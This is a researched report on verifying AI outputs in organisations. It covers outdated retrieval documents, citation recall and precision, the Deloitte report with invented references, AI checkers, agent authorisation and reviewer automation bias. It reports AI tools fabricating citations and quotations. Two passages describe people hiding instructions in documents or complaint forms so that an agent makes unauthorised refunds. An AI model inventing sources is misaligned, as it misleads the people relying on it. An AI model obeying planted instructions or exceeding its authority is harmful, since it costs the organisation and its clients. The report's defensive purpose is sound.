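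Ahmed and colleagues tested whether outdated documents make models give wrong answers to questions they had answered correctly. They collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and online platform policies where official sources showed that the right answer had changed. They first asked each model the question alone. If it answered correctly, they asked again with an outdated document in the prompt and counted how often the answer became wrong. When the document had a neutral label that included its year, this happened in 37 per cent of medical cases for a Qwen model and 30 per cent for a Llama model. When the prompt also told the model to follow the document if it conflicted with the model's existing knowledge, the rates rose to 75 and 66 per cent. GPT-5.5, a stronger model, got 83 medical answers right when asked the questions alone, but 74 of them became wrong when one outdated document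 was added to each prompt.

Many organisations give their assistants that sort of instruction to stop them inventing things, and it is a sensible precaution when the documents are current. Ahmed and colleagues found that models followed up-to-date documents in 97 to 100 per cent of trials. Following documents this closely causes errors when they are out of date. Each test prompt contained only one document, a single statement, so the rates may not carry over to a system that retrieves several full passages. On the other hand, the tested models already had the right answer from training, whereas the council's assistant almost certainly learned nothing about a local grant in training and so has nothing to check edition 6 against.

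A second experiment suggests that it helps to state in the prompt when old advice stopped applying. For 50 of these changes, the researchers showed four models the old document twice, once with a question dated while the document was still valid and once with a question dated later. Changing the question date alone made little difference. When the prompt also stated the date the old advice stopped applying, the largest Qwen model switched to the current answer in all 50 cases. The largest Llama model switched in 47 cases when this date was given in a sentence and in all 50 when it was given in a small table. Smaller models improved less.

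People can also exploit these weaknesses on purpose. Someone who can get text into a collection, through an uploaded form or a public web page, could add a false figure, alter a true one, or hide instructions to the model where a human reader might not notice them. A model receives its instructions and its documents as one stretch of text, so it may follow a command that came from a document. *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (2026) tests systems on documents with a misleading sentence added at the start. Deception may take little effort, since Schuster and colleagues found that pasting the same unsupported claim twice was enough to sway all 13 models. A stored hash exposes changes made after the council received a file, but not errors that were already in it. The council should therefore let only named staff add to the collection that holds its rules, and keep applicants' documents out of it.

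### Writing the order into retrieval

An organisation could describe its order of sources in the prompt and leave the model to apply it. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) uses a prompt of this type, with instructions to put conflicting documents in date order and ignore values that a later one has replaced. The prompt specifies only the year for which the answer should hold, which would be too coarse for the council because both income limits applied during the same year. One of the prompts in *Detecting Is Not Resolving* gives priority to documents retrieved more recently. That is safe only if later searches return newer documents, and a search in May could easily return edition 6.

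A more dependable approach is to have ordinary software apply the order before the model sees any passages. For each application, the software would remove every passage that does not cover the area or was not in force on the date that determines the limit. It would sort the rest by authority, with the regulations first, then guidance, then summaries. In the prompt, it would label each passage with its issuer and dates in force, using the explicit form that worked for the larger models. If two passages of equal rank still disagreed, or no passage remained, it would stop and send the case to a caseworker. The software has to enforce that last step because models rarely decline to answer. When Schuster and colleagues offered "Can't be answered" as an option, nine of the 13 models gave it an average probability of about 12 per cent or less, although the models had too little information to settle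 the conflict.

Some evidence suggests this kind of sorting helps. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* reports that VersionRAG, which tracks document versions, correctly answered 90 per cent of a set of version questions, against 58 per cent for ordinary retrieval. Merely favouring newer documents helps less. When Ahmed and colleagues tried it on searches that returned one current and two outdated documents, it cut the rate of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points. The benefit was small when dates were missing, and wrong dates could push outdated documents to the top of the results.

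For the applicant on £29,200, the software would remove edition 6 because it ended on 31 March. The assistant would receive the £30,000 limit and should return "eligible". For the person who applied on 28 March, the same filter would keep edition 6 and remove edition 7.

All of this depends on someone having entered the end date of edition 6. The simplest safeguard is software that won't load edition 7 until the user enters which edition it replaces and the date of the change. This doesn't cover the training slides and the standard letter, which are not editions. The council can find them through the provenance record if it recorded that they derived from edition 6. If someone copied the figure by hand, the council will have to search the whole collection for "£28,000".

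## Checking that the evidence supports the output

Filtering by date keeps edition 6 out of the prompt, but the assistant can still misread edition 7 or cite one of its passages for a claim the passage doesn't establish. Somebody has to check the claims in the output against the sources. The work is slow but not difficult, and software can do some of it.

### Splitting the output into claims

Suppose the assistant, now working from edition 7, drafts a letter awarding the grant to the applicant whose income is £29,200. The checker first splits the letter into claims, which are statements that can be true or false independently. The sentence "Your income of £29,200 is below the £30,000 limit, so you qualify" contains three. The checker needs a payslip to confirm the income and the regulations to confirm the limit. The third claim, that the applicant qualifies, needs no separate source, but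 it follows only if income is the sole condition for the grant, so the checker has to test the reasoning.

Careless splitting changes what a claim means. If the letter gives a limit of £30,000 "for applications made on or after 1 April", the claim "the limit is £30,000" omits that condition, and a passage about another year might appear to support it. Splitting can also separate a pronoun from what it refers to. A checker can't verify "It rose in April" until somebody replaces "it" with "the income limit for the housing grant".

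Some sentences need no source. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which describes a way to train AI research tools, uses an AI judge to decide which sentences need a citation. Numbers, results, comparisons and attributions do, while transitions, restatements of the question and summaries of claims already cited do not. Exempting summaries is risky in an organisation's own documents, because a cautious finding in the body of a report can easily become a firm one in its summary.

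### Checking the source, the quotation and the context

For each claim, the checker finds the cited passage. A citation that gives a 40-page document but no page or paragraph is hardly better than none, and the checker can reasonably send it back.

The next step is to confirm that the source exists by looking it up somewhere other than the AI system that cited it, such as a publisher's catalogue, a journal's contents page or a court's database. The author, title, year and page numbers should all match the citation. Testing the link is not enough, because a real source's page may have moved and a working link may lead to something other than the cited source.

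If the output quotes the source, the words must be exact. A program can search for the quotation in the stored copy, ignoring differences in spacing and line breaks, and pass any close but inexact match to a person. A small difference can matter a great deal, since changing "may" to "must" turns a power into a duty.

The checker then reads the passage with its heading and the surrounding paragraphs, and judges whether somebody who accepted the passage would have to accept the claim. A text search cannot make this judgement. Claims commonly fail this test in four ways.

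A cited source may be fabricated, or it may be real but fail to support the claim. For example, a letter might state how much a grant pays but cite a page that only explains how to apply. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) separates these two faults because they need different tests. A catalogue search shows whether a source exists, but not whether it supports the claim.

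A source may also support only part of an answer. In the council's old guidance, the sentence about the £28,000 limit came under a heading that restricted it to properties inside the city boundary. An answer that cited the sentence for the whole council area would be right about properties inside the boundary but unsupported for the rest.

Finally, the output may omit contrary evidence. The next paragraph of that guidance exempted disabled applicants from the limit. A refusal to a disabled applicant could cite the limit accurately and still be wrong, and a checker who read only the quoted sentence would approve it. Omissions are the hardest fault to find because there is no bad citation to notice. The checker has to look for missing evidence, for example by searching the collection for "unless", "except" and "does not apply", or by asking a colleague who knows the scheme.

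A passage may support an AI output but still be too weak for how the output will be used. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health misinformation, addresses whether a source is adequate for what the reader intends to do, given its study design, date, population and institutional authority. A small trial in young adults may fully support a statement about young adults but be a poor basis for treating an 80-year-old patient.

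### Citation recall and precision

Two fractions summarise the results of such a check. Citation recall is the fraction of claims needing support that are supported. Citation precision is the fraction of citations that support their claim. The council's award letter might score as follows, with each use of a source counted as one citation.

| Claim in the letter | Sources cited | Result |
|---|---|---|
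| The income limit is £30,000 for applications made on or after 1 April | The regulations; guidance, edition 7 | Both support it |
| Your income is £29,200 | Payslips | Supports it |
| Your home is inside the city boundary | Address register | Supports it |
| The grant pays up to £4,000 | Guidance, edition 7 | Supports it |
| We will pay you within 14 days | Guidance, edition 7 | Does not support it: the passage sets a 14-day target for decisions, not payments |

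Four of the five claims have support, so recall is 4 ÷ 5 = 0.80. Five of the six citations support their claims, so precision is 5 ÷ 6, or about 0.83.

An organisation needs both precision and recall because each is easy to improve without improving the letter. If the assistant deleted the citation for the 14-day promise but kept the promise, precision would rise to 1.00. Recall would stay at 0.80, and the applicant would still expect the money within 14 days. If the assistant instead added four irrelevant citations to the first claim, recall would stay the same, but precision would fall to 0.50 and the caseworker would waste time opening them.

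Both fractions also give every claim equal weight, although an unsupported income limit could decide the case and an unsupported payment date is only a nuisance. A council that sets a minimum score should therefore also require support for every claim that eligibility depends on.

### A perfect score for the wrong refusal

The original refusal is wrong, but it scores higher on these measures than the award letter. It makes two claims that need sources, citing edition 6 for the income limit of £28,000 and the payslips for the applicant's income of £29,200. Each source supports the claim it is cited for, so recall and precision are both 1.00.

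Part of the fault is that the checker left the date out of the claim. The refusal relies on the limit being £28,000 for an application made in May. The citation doesn't support the claim once that date is included, because edition 6 expired on 31 March.

### How often citations hold up

Recent measurements suggest that AI research tools usually cite real pages on the right subject, but that those pages support the claim much less often. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues at the consultancy PwC, 2026) tested 14 models on 130 research questions. Each model searched the web and wrote a report with links. Software paired each sentence with its citation and tried to open the page. An AI judge then decided whether the page was on the same topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. A citation failed if the page contradicted the facts or did not contain them,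 or if the judge was unsure. The results for four of the models show the pattern.

| Model | Link opens | Page is on topic | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who clicks a few links and sees relevant pages will therefore think better of these reports than they deserve.

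Allowing more searches made citations less reliable. Onweller and colleagues varied the maximum number of tool calls (searches and similar steps) for two of the models. When the maximum rose from 2 to 150, the share of citations that supported the facts they were cited for fell from 79 to 17 per cent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Links kept working and pages stayed on topic throughout. The researchers think the models mix up facts when they have too much material to combine, which is plausible. Two models are not many, but the result is a good reason not to treat a long list of sources as a sign of careful work.

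The scores are probably somewhat harsh because the software applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including some that the citation may not have been meant to cover.

Other tests give higher figures. *DeepResearch Bench* (2025) sets 100 research tasks and measures whether the page at each link supports the claim. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* reports that the benchmark's results range from 78 per cent for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94 per cent for Claude with web search, and notes that the method assumes the links can be opened. Onweller and colleagues took some of their questions from the same benchmark, so different questions can't fully explain the difference in figures. The models and the rules for counting support also differed. Even at 78 per cent, a report with 100 citations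 would contain about 22 that do not support their claims.

Citations look no more reliable in medicine and law. The same paper describes DRACO, a test built from 100 tasks, across ten fields, that people had given to the search company Perplexity. The best system scored 65 per cent for citation quality, and the marking schemes for medicine and law carried the heaviest penalties. *When fluency outpaces provenance* describes SourceCheckup, a study of whether cited sources supported the medical statements in AI answers. There too, answers with valid links were not always fully supported, even when the model retrieved documents before writing.

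An organisation can't take any of these percentages as the error rate of its own tool. They come from open web research, while the council's assistant searches a small collection that staff control. The council would do better to check a few hundred of its assistant's claims.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, a computer system that automates penalties for people on welfare. The contract was worth about A$440,000. The department agreed that Deloitte could use an AI tool to analyse the system's code.

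The trouble came from two other uses of AI just before publication, which Deloitte described in a letter of 2 September 2025 that the Department of Finance has released. Its team gave an AI tool its list of sources and draft citations and asked it to complete them in the required style. The team also gave a tool an existing summary of *Amato*, a court case about a welfare debt, and asked for a shorter one. Both jobs can introduce errors, even though they sound clerical. A language model asked to complete a reference with missing details will tend to supply plausible ones, and a model given only a summary of a case has no court documents to quote from.

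The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), the client, looked at the footnotes before Deloitte delivered the final report. Emails released by DEWR include a list of 12 "formatting issues" sent to Deloitte on 1 July 2025. Nine were broken links and three concerned page numbers. A list of such issues would not include an invented book with no link, and the final report, dated 4 July, still cited one.

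Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher in health and welfare law, noticed it. Castanet's *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors* reports that he found up to 20 errors, starting with a book that a colleague, Lisa Burton Crawford, had supposedly written outside her own field. He told the press, and a journalist's questions reached DEWR on 22 and 27 August. These were among the faults:

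| In the report | What a check would have found |
|---|---|
| A book by Crawford on welfare administration, cited in six footnotes | The book does not exist |
| Two sentences attributed to "Justice Davis", from paragraphs 25 and 26 of the orders in *Amato* | Justice Davies's orders contain no such words and no such paragraphs |
| A case number for *Amato*, used in three places | The number belongs to an unrelated migration case |
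| Another quotation, placed at paragraph 30 | The words are in paragraph 9 |
| An article by Terry Carney, used to support a recommendation | The real article has a different title, and may not support the recommendation |

A catalogue search and a text search of the court's orders would have exposed the first four. Finding the problem with the Carney article required reading it. According to the journalist, the article argued against the position that Deloitte used it to justify. Deloitte replied that the conflict was "largely academic in nature" and explained why a more modular computer system would allow more individual treatment. That explanation may well be a good argument for the recommendation, but it isn't evidence that Carney's article makes the same argument, and Deloitte didn't cite a passage in its letter that does.

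Deloitte first said, on 22 August, that the errors were confined to footnotes and the reference list. Five days later, the journalist asked about the invented quotation. Rudge thought the quotation was more serious than the false references, because the report was in effect an audit of whether the department was obeying the law. He said Deloitte had used his colleagues' work as "tokens of legitimacy" without reading it.

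The way Deloitte replaced the bad references lends some support to this. Its letter of 22 August kept the claims and supplied new sources. The six footnotes that had cited various pages of Crawford's non-existent book now all cited one chapter she wrote with two other people, without page numbers. Deloitte replaced an invented article by Carolyn Adams on social security with a real article by her about the office of the Australian Information Commissioner. The new sources exist, but a checker would have to start again with each claim and find the passage that establishes it. MBIE's fictional consultancy, which had a similar accident, adopted a better rule, under which staff replace or remove any content they cannot verify against an original source.

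The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) demanded its final payment back. In correspondence DEWR released, a deputy secretary asked for A$97,587.11 on 8 September, writing that the payment had been for a report of professional quality. She also complained that nobody had told DEWR that AI had caused the errors. *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025), a press release from the Greens, a party critical of Deloitte, says that finance officials confirmed the refund at a Senate hearing. The refund was about 22 per cent of the contract's value.

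Deloitte delivered a corrected report on 26 September, after a review directed by its chief risk officer. It had different citations, a revised account of *Amato* and a note on the AI tool used for the code. Deloitte's covering letter doesn't mention a similar note on the tools used for the citations. The firm maintained that its findings and recommendations were unaffected. This is believable for the findings that came from the code, but less so for statements about the law that relied on *Amato*. A third version, with further corrections, replaced the report on 3 February 2026, according to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

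Deloitte told the finance department that its staff had reviewed the AI output before using it and had corrected some errors but not all. Its chief executive was blunter in the letter of apology (Deloitte, 2025), accepting that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Deloitte already had a policy of checking AI outputs against the source material and had trained the whole team to do so.

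### Using a second AI model as the checker

Checking every citation by hand takes a lot of staff time. Over a third of the managers in GWI's survey use some form of checking by a second model, which can read thousands of claims and passages overnight. The organisation still has to decide what to ask the second model, how to measure its mistakes, and what to do about mistakes that both models make.

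The wording of the question affects what the second model checks. *Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt* describes a hypothetical patient who asks a model to check an earlier answer. The study's prompt asks how truthful a statement is and requests the web domains of relevant search results. That is a reasonable request from a patient, but it doesn't test whether a cited passage supports the statement, because a true statement can have an invented citation and a domain name doesn't identify the passage. To check support, the organisation should give the second model one claim and the cited passage with its surrounding text, and have it copy out the words that establish the claim. Software can then confirm that those words are in the source.

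Instructions for AI judges can also be lenient. *DEEPRUBRIC* calculates precision by asking whether a passage backs "some key points" of a statement, so partial support counts. *AstaBench* (2025), a set of tests for scientific research tools, is more lenient when only the title of a reference is available. It instructs the judge to count the reference as supporting if the title suggests that the paper is likely to be relevant. This may be a fair compromise for comparing research tools when papers are hard to obtain, but a consultancy that used the same rule to clear a report could have accepted the invented book attributed to Crawford because its title sounded relevant.

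There is less published evidence on how often AI judges agree with human judges than their wide use would suggest. Onweller and colleagues adjusted their fact-checking judge after people reviewed 50 to 100 of its decisions. If people agreed with 90 out of 100 decisions, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate of agreement would be roughly 82 to 95 per cent. The paper also cites AttributionBench, an earlier test in which a GPT-3.5 model trained for the task scored only 80 per cent at deciding whether sources supported claims. That model is now very old, and current ones probably do better.

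A high rate of agreement can also hide the errors that matter, as overall accuracy could for Drug A. Suppose experts examine 100 claims and find that 80 are supported and 20 are not. A checker that rejects 14 of the unsupported claims and 4 of the supported ones would agree with the experts on 90 claims, but it would still let through 6 of the 20 unsupported claims. The organisation should therefore record the share of unsupported claims that the checker catches and, separately, the share of supported claims that it rejects.

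Experts do not always check evidence consistently. When DEWR checked the footnotes in Deloitte's report, staff marked each one "Accurate" or "Review required". Five footnotes cited an ombudsman's report as number 3 of 2017, when it was number 2. Staff flagged the mistake in three of them and missed it in the other two. Their checklist also had no column for whether a source supported the sentence that cited it.

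### Errors that both models make

A second checker helps most when its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. If the first checker misses 6 of the 20 unsupported claims and the second independently misses 30 per cent of such claims, only about two get past both. If the second checker misses the same six, all six still get through.

The checking model will probably make some of the same errors as the model that wrote the output. Two models that learned the same false fact in training may both read it into a passage that doesn't contain it. Onweller and colleagues cite research in which AI judges favoured longer answers and answers like their own, so a model from the same family as the writer is an especially poor checker. A model from another company may reduce these problems, but it can't recover a date or heading that the software removed.

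An organisation can test for overlap by planting errors. It takes letters that experts have approved and alters a figure, swaps two citations, cites a repealed rule, or deletes the sentence that mentions an exemption. It then counts how many of each kind of error the checker finds. If the checker catches nearly all the altered figures but almost none of the missing exemptions, staff know they still have to look for missing exemptions themselves.

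### Exact matching and human samples

Software that makes exact comparisons should run before any AI checker. It can confirm that a quotation is in the stored source, that a case number belongs to the named case, and that each figure in a letter appears in the cited passage. It doesn't share a language model's tendencies and gives the same result every time, so it would have treated the ombudsman's report identically in all five footnotes. However, it can't recognise an accurate paraphrase or an outdated rule.

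People then check a random sample of claims, which must include some that the AI checker approved. If they review only rejected claims, they will learn how often the checker raises false alarms but not what it misses. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) uses a manageable design to find citation mistakes in three research systems, each made up of several AI agents. The researchers ran 20 research tasks and drew up to ten sentences per agent from each task. From the resulting sample of about 200 sentences per agent, they discarded any that needed no citation, using a test from an earlier benchmark called LongCite.

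If the council's staff checked 200 claims in the same way and found 20 unsupported, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 6 to 15 per cent. The uncertainty would be greater if many of the claims came from the same few letters, because one mistake can be repeated, as when a single invented book appeared in six of Deloitte's footnotes. The council should therefore check a few claims from each of many letters. It should also sample the letters it sent, because a letter regenerated from the same application may cite different passages.

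Splitting an answer into claims can help these reviewers too. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes a system that breaks medical answers into single facts and links each one to a source document. The paper cites a randomised study in which clinicians trusted recommendations laid out this way substantially more than those with conventional explanations. The layout lets a doctor check one fact against one passage quickly, but it could raise trust just as much when the links are wrong. A hospital would therefore want to measure how many planted errors its doctors catch with the layout, as well as how much they like it.

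## Checking who may act on an output

Suppose the corrected assistant drafts an award letter for the applicant on £29,200, with a sound citation for every claim. The council still has to establish who may send the letter and pay the grant, because neither the quality of the draft nor the assistant's access to the payment system determines this.

### From the regulations to the caseworker

*De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes how authority to act usually passes down through a company. The board sets the strategy and delegates functions to managers. The managers write detailed rules and delegate the daily work to front-line staff, along with some discretion for cases the rules don't cover.

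In a public body, the chain of authority starts with legislation. For example, housing regulations might give a council the power to award grants. The council's scheme of delegation, a written list of which officers may take which decisions, then passes that power to the head of housing, who authorises named people in the grants team. Nobody can pass on more power than they hold, so a checker has to look at every link.

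| Who | What they may do | Limit | Until | May they delegate it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head of housing | Decide all grant applications | The annual budget | They leave the post | Yes, to named staff |
| Senior officer | Award or refuse | £4,000 per grant | 31 March next year | No |
| Caseworker | Award only | £4,000 per grant, £40,000 a month | 31 March next year | No |
| Assistant | Draft assessments and letters | No payments | The end of each assessment | No |

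If a caseworker's authorisation ran out on 31 March and nobody renewed it, any award she approves in May is unauthorised, even if she is competent, the applicant qualifies and her login still works.

The last row needs separate treatment because software may not be able to hold a power that an officer can. Caetano and colleagues point out that algorithms are not legal subjects, so nobody can give them a decision-maker's legal authority. In England, the Local Government Act 1972 lets a council delegate its functions to a committee, a sub-committee, an officer or another council, and software is none of these. The assistant's row therefore lists what officers let a tool do for them, and the officers answer for the result. Canada's directive, by contrast, lets systems make lower-impact decisions without a person, so an organisation has to read the law behind the particular power.

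Automation can also leave nobody to exercise a discretionary power. For example, if a council allows caseworkers to accept a bank statement from someone who has lost a payslip, it must decide who will exercise that discretion once software does the assessments.

### Access is not permission

Suppose a retailer connects an AI agent to its payment system so it can issue refunds. Company policy allows refunds of up to £50 without a supervisor, but the agent's access key works for any amount. If a customer asks for £900 and the agent sends the command, the payment system will pay, even though the agent has no authority to make that refund.

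Ordinary access controls leave this gap open. Many programs use the OAuth 2.0 standard to give other programs limited access, in units called scopes. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that a scope for reading files does not specify the purpose, which documents the task needs, who may receive the contents, how many times the program may use the access, or that access ends with the task. The paper calls the result "authority drift", meaning that when a program acts, its permission is broader, longer-lasting or harder to trace than what someone originally granted.

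A related failure is the confused deputy problem, in which someone with limited access tricks a program into using its wider access for them. For example, a customer might write "refund the whole order" in a complaint form that an AI agent reads. A £50 refund limit in the agent's prompt is weak protection because a model may follow commands it finds in documents, so the payment software has to enforce the limit.

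Researchers have proposed several ways to limit an agent's permissions. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) surveys credentials whose permissions can only become narrower as one agent passes them to another. In some of these designs, a model chooses the first set of permissions by matching them to the task. The cryptography prevents later agents from widening that set, but it can't correct a first set that was too broad. Other designs keep a history of the session and reject forbidden combinations of actions. For example, the council might let an agent update bank details or prepare a payment, but not both for the same applicant in one session.

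Organisations that limit single payments also need to limit the total, since an agent could make 25 payments of £4,000 in a few minutes. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes holding staff and agents to the same organisational record of authority, and reserving the money before issuing a single-use credential. Reserving the money stops simultaneous payments from exceeding the limit together. Suppose a caseworker has £5,000 left of her monthly limit and the software processes two £4,000 awards at once. If it checks both against the balance before paying either, both pass and she ends up £3,000 over. The second award would fail if the software reserved the first £4,000 before checking it.

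When an AI agent deals with an outside organisation, that organisation needs to check the agent's authority too. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) says a bank or supplier should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that the agent has permission for the action.

### Approval before the letter goes out

In the council's scheme, the assistant proposes a decision, a caseworker may approve an award, and a refusal needs a senior officer's approval. The council has some chance of recovering a grant it paid by mistake, but an applicant who loses a tenancy after a wrong refusal may never get it back. The council therefore needs limits based on how reversible an action is as well as how much it costs, because limits based on cost alone would require the least authority for a refusal, which costs the council nothing.

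Approval has to come before the action and apply to that exact action. Otherwise, an agent could get approval for one action and then take another. According to *Provable Authority*, Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses a hash to tie a user's signed authorisation to the contents of the transaction. If an officer approves a payment of £2,400 to one bank account and the agent later changes the amount or the account, the hash no longer matches and the payment should fail.

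The person who approves an output should also not have prepared it. This rule is an old protection against fraud and error, and AI makes it easier to break by accident. A caseworker who uploads the payslips, writes the prompt and then approves the answer is checking her own work, although it may feel like reviewing somebody else's. For larger risks, the council could require several approvers. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) calls this group delegation, in which an authorisation is valid only if, say, two of three named people give it. That makes fraud harder, but two officers who read the same quotation from edition 6 could easily make the same mistake.

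The system should record the authority check as well as the approval. SC Media points out that a log showing somebody authorised a transfer doesn't show whether anyone confirmed that the authority was valid and had not expired.

### How often people approve wrong outputs

These checks mean that an authorised person sees the output, but that person may still accept a wrong answer. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that closely resembles the housing case. Between May and July 2025, the researchers gave 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles non-profits 45 multiple-choice questions about the rules for food stamps. Thirty-one caseworkers worked alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside every question. The researchers varied the number of wrong suggestions from none to 21.

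On questions where at least some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion from the chatbot, people working alone were right 38 per cent of the time, and a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by 18 percentage points. Four of these questions were easy, meaning that at least three-quarters of the unaided group answered them correctly. On those, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by about two-thirds. That figure is rough because it rests on so few questions, but it suggests that people gave up answers they would have got right alone. Caseworkers said they followed about 70 per cent of suggestions, and their agreement did not vary significantly with the chatbot's quality. Their estimates of its accuracy had almost no correlation with its actual accuracy, so they couldn't tell a good chatbot from a bad one.

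The trial also shows why organisations want these tools. Caseworkers without a chatbot scored 49 per cent, and those with one scored 21 percentage points higher on average. But those with a chatbot that was at least 96 per cent accurate scored only about 76 per cent, because they rejected many correct suggestions. If the council's assistant were that good, a reviewer like these caseworkers would make its decisions worse. The questions were deliberately hard, though, and the caseworkers dealt with many programmes, so staff who specialise in one grant should do better.

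How often reviewers catch an error also depends on the kind of error. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures that were taken from company reports and presented as an AI system's suggestions. The workers accepted 18 per cent of the suggestions with spelling-type mistakes, such as confused digits, and about 23 per cent of those taken from the wrong year or category. They accepted 69 per cent of the errors that they could find only by understanding the rules for what counted. The main part of the task had four errors, so each percentage is based on very few tables.

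The council's wrong refusal is one of the hard errors, because its figures all match the quoted source but it relies on the wrong rule. If officers caught only 31 per cent of such errors, the £8 review in the earlier cost example would no longer pay for itself.

Professional training doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Doctors who received wrong recommendations in three of the six cases scored 14 percentage points lower than those who received no wrong ones. Every doctor had taken the course, so the trial doesn't show whether it helped.

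Experience seems to help people catch AI errors, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a medical review, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. The researchers first showed ten correct suggestions to build confidence, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong, which is probably a higher error rate than a hospital would knowingly accept.

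*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), however, found four studies without automation bias, against nine with it. All four tested experts on tasks that fitted their work, and the studies that did find bias in those conditions found much less of it. Many of the others used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and have no stake in the answer. Those incentives are also an objection to Beck and colleagues' experiment, although they saw signs that their workers were trying hard. The objection is less convincing against the mammogram study.

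*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a lower rate among pathology experts, who judged whether tumour cells made up more or less than a quarter of a sample. The experts abandoned a correct judgement after wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7 per cent. The 560 include cases where the advice was right, so the rate among cases with wrong advice was higher. Correct advice led them to fix a wrong judgement in only 29 assessments.

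### What helps reviewers catch errors

The pathology experts had made their own estimates before they saw the advice, which may partly explain the low figure. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) also had participants judge first, in an identification task with members of the public and people from the US Military Academy, and the rate of automation bias was below 10 per cent in both groups. These experiments involved different people and tasks from the others, so they can't show how much the order itself helped. Judging first takes about as much time as a full manual assessment. The council might reserve it for refusals and a random sample of awards. The officer would write down the income limit and the result before the assistant's label appears.

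Warnings about individual AI outputs may help people judge them. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested two cues together in a trial with 72 AI-trained doctors. One group saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark, then a traffic light for each recommendation based on ratings from three other language models. The researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Doctors who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who didn't (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effects of the two cues. Because the errors were planted, it also doesn't show how well the traffic light catches mistakes that the models share.

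Showing the evidence behind an output is a less reliable safeguard than it sounds. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that explanations of an AI system's reasoning do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. It also reports that people defer more to outputs that are harder to verify. Evidence should therefore help most when it makes checking easier. The wrong refusal already came with a genuine quotation, but the officer also needed to see the date edition 6 expired.

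Rejecting an AI output should take no more effort than approving it. When Beck and colleagues required workers to enter the right figure after rejecting a suggestion, the workers accepted more of the wrong suggestions but also more of the correct ones, so overall accuracy hardly changed. Many approval screens similarly require one click to approve and a form to refuse. The council could ask for a short reason in both cases.

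Organisations sometimes plant known errors to keep reviewers alert, but there is little evidence that this works. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, workers who began with three wrong suggestions did no better afterwards than those who began with three correct ones, and a bonus for the most accurate workers made no meaningful difference either. None of the workers were told which errors they had missed, and that feedback may well be what helps.

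The council can still use planted errors to measure how well review works. If it slips 50 wrong labels into the queue and officers catch 20, it can estimate that review catches between a quarter and just over half of such errors. It must withdraw every planted label before a letter goes out.

### What a named approver can answer for

One argument for a named approver is that someone must answer for the decision, and this holds even if approvers miss some mistakes. Software can't explain itself at an appeal, face discipline or resign, and a council that blames "the system" leaves the applicant with nobody to argue with. The Scottish Government likewise holds that people remain responsible for decisions and must be able to challenge and override the output. Naming approvers may also make them more careful, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias seems to vary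 with accountability, as well as with the task and the interface.

Critics reply that requiring an officer's signature can make the officer take the blame for a decision they had little control over. Suppose a senior officer has one minute to review each refusal, cannot open the payslips, and must justify every disagreement to a manager. When the applicant on £29,200 appeals, the council can name the officer as the person who approved the refusal, although the officer had no realistic chance of catching the error. The managers who chose the assistant, loaded edition 6 and set the pace of work are much harder to identify from the file.

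Both sides are partly right. Naming an approver ensures that somebody has to answer for the decision, but it doesn't show that the person could have made a different one. *Stuck on Suggestions* partly supports the critics' point about time. Time pressure did not make the experts accept wrong advice more often, but it did seem to make the resulting errors larger. The mammogram study showed that skill matters too. The power to refuse is easier to secure than time or skill, and an approver without it cannot stop a bad decision. A fair arrangement would hold the officer responsible for reading what they could, and a named manager responsible for the assistant, its documents and the conditions of review.

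### Meaningful human involvement in UK law

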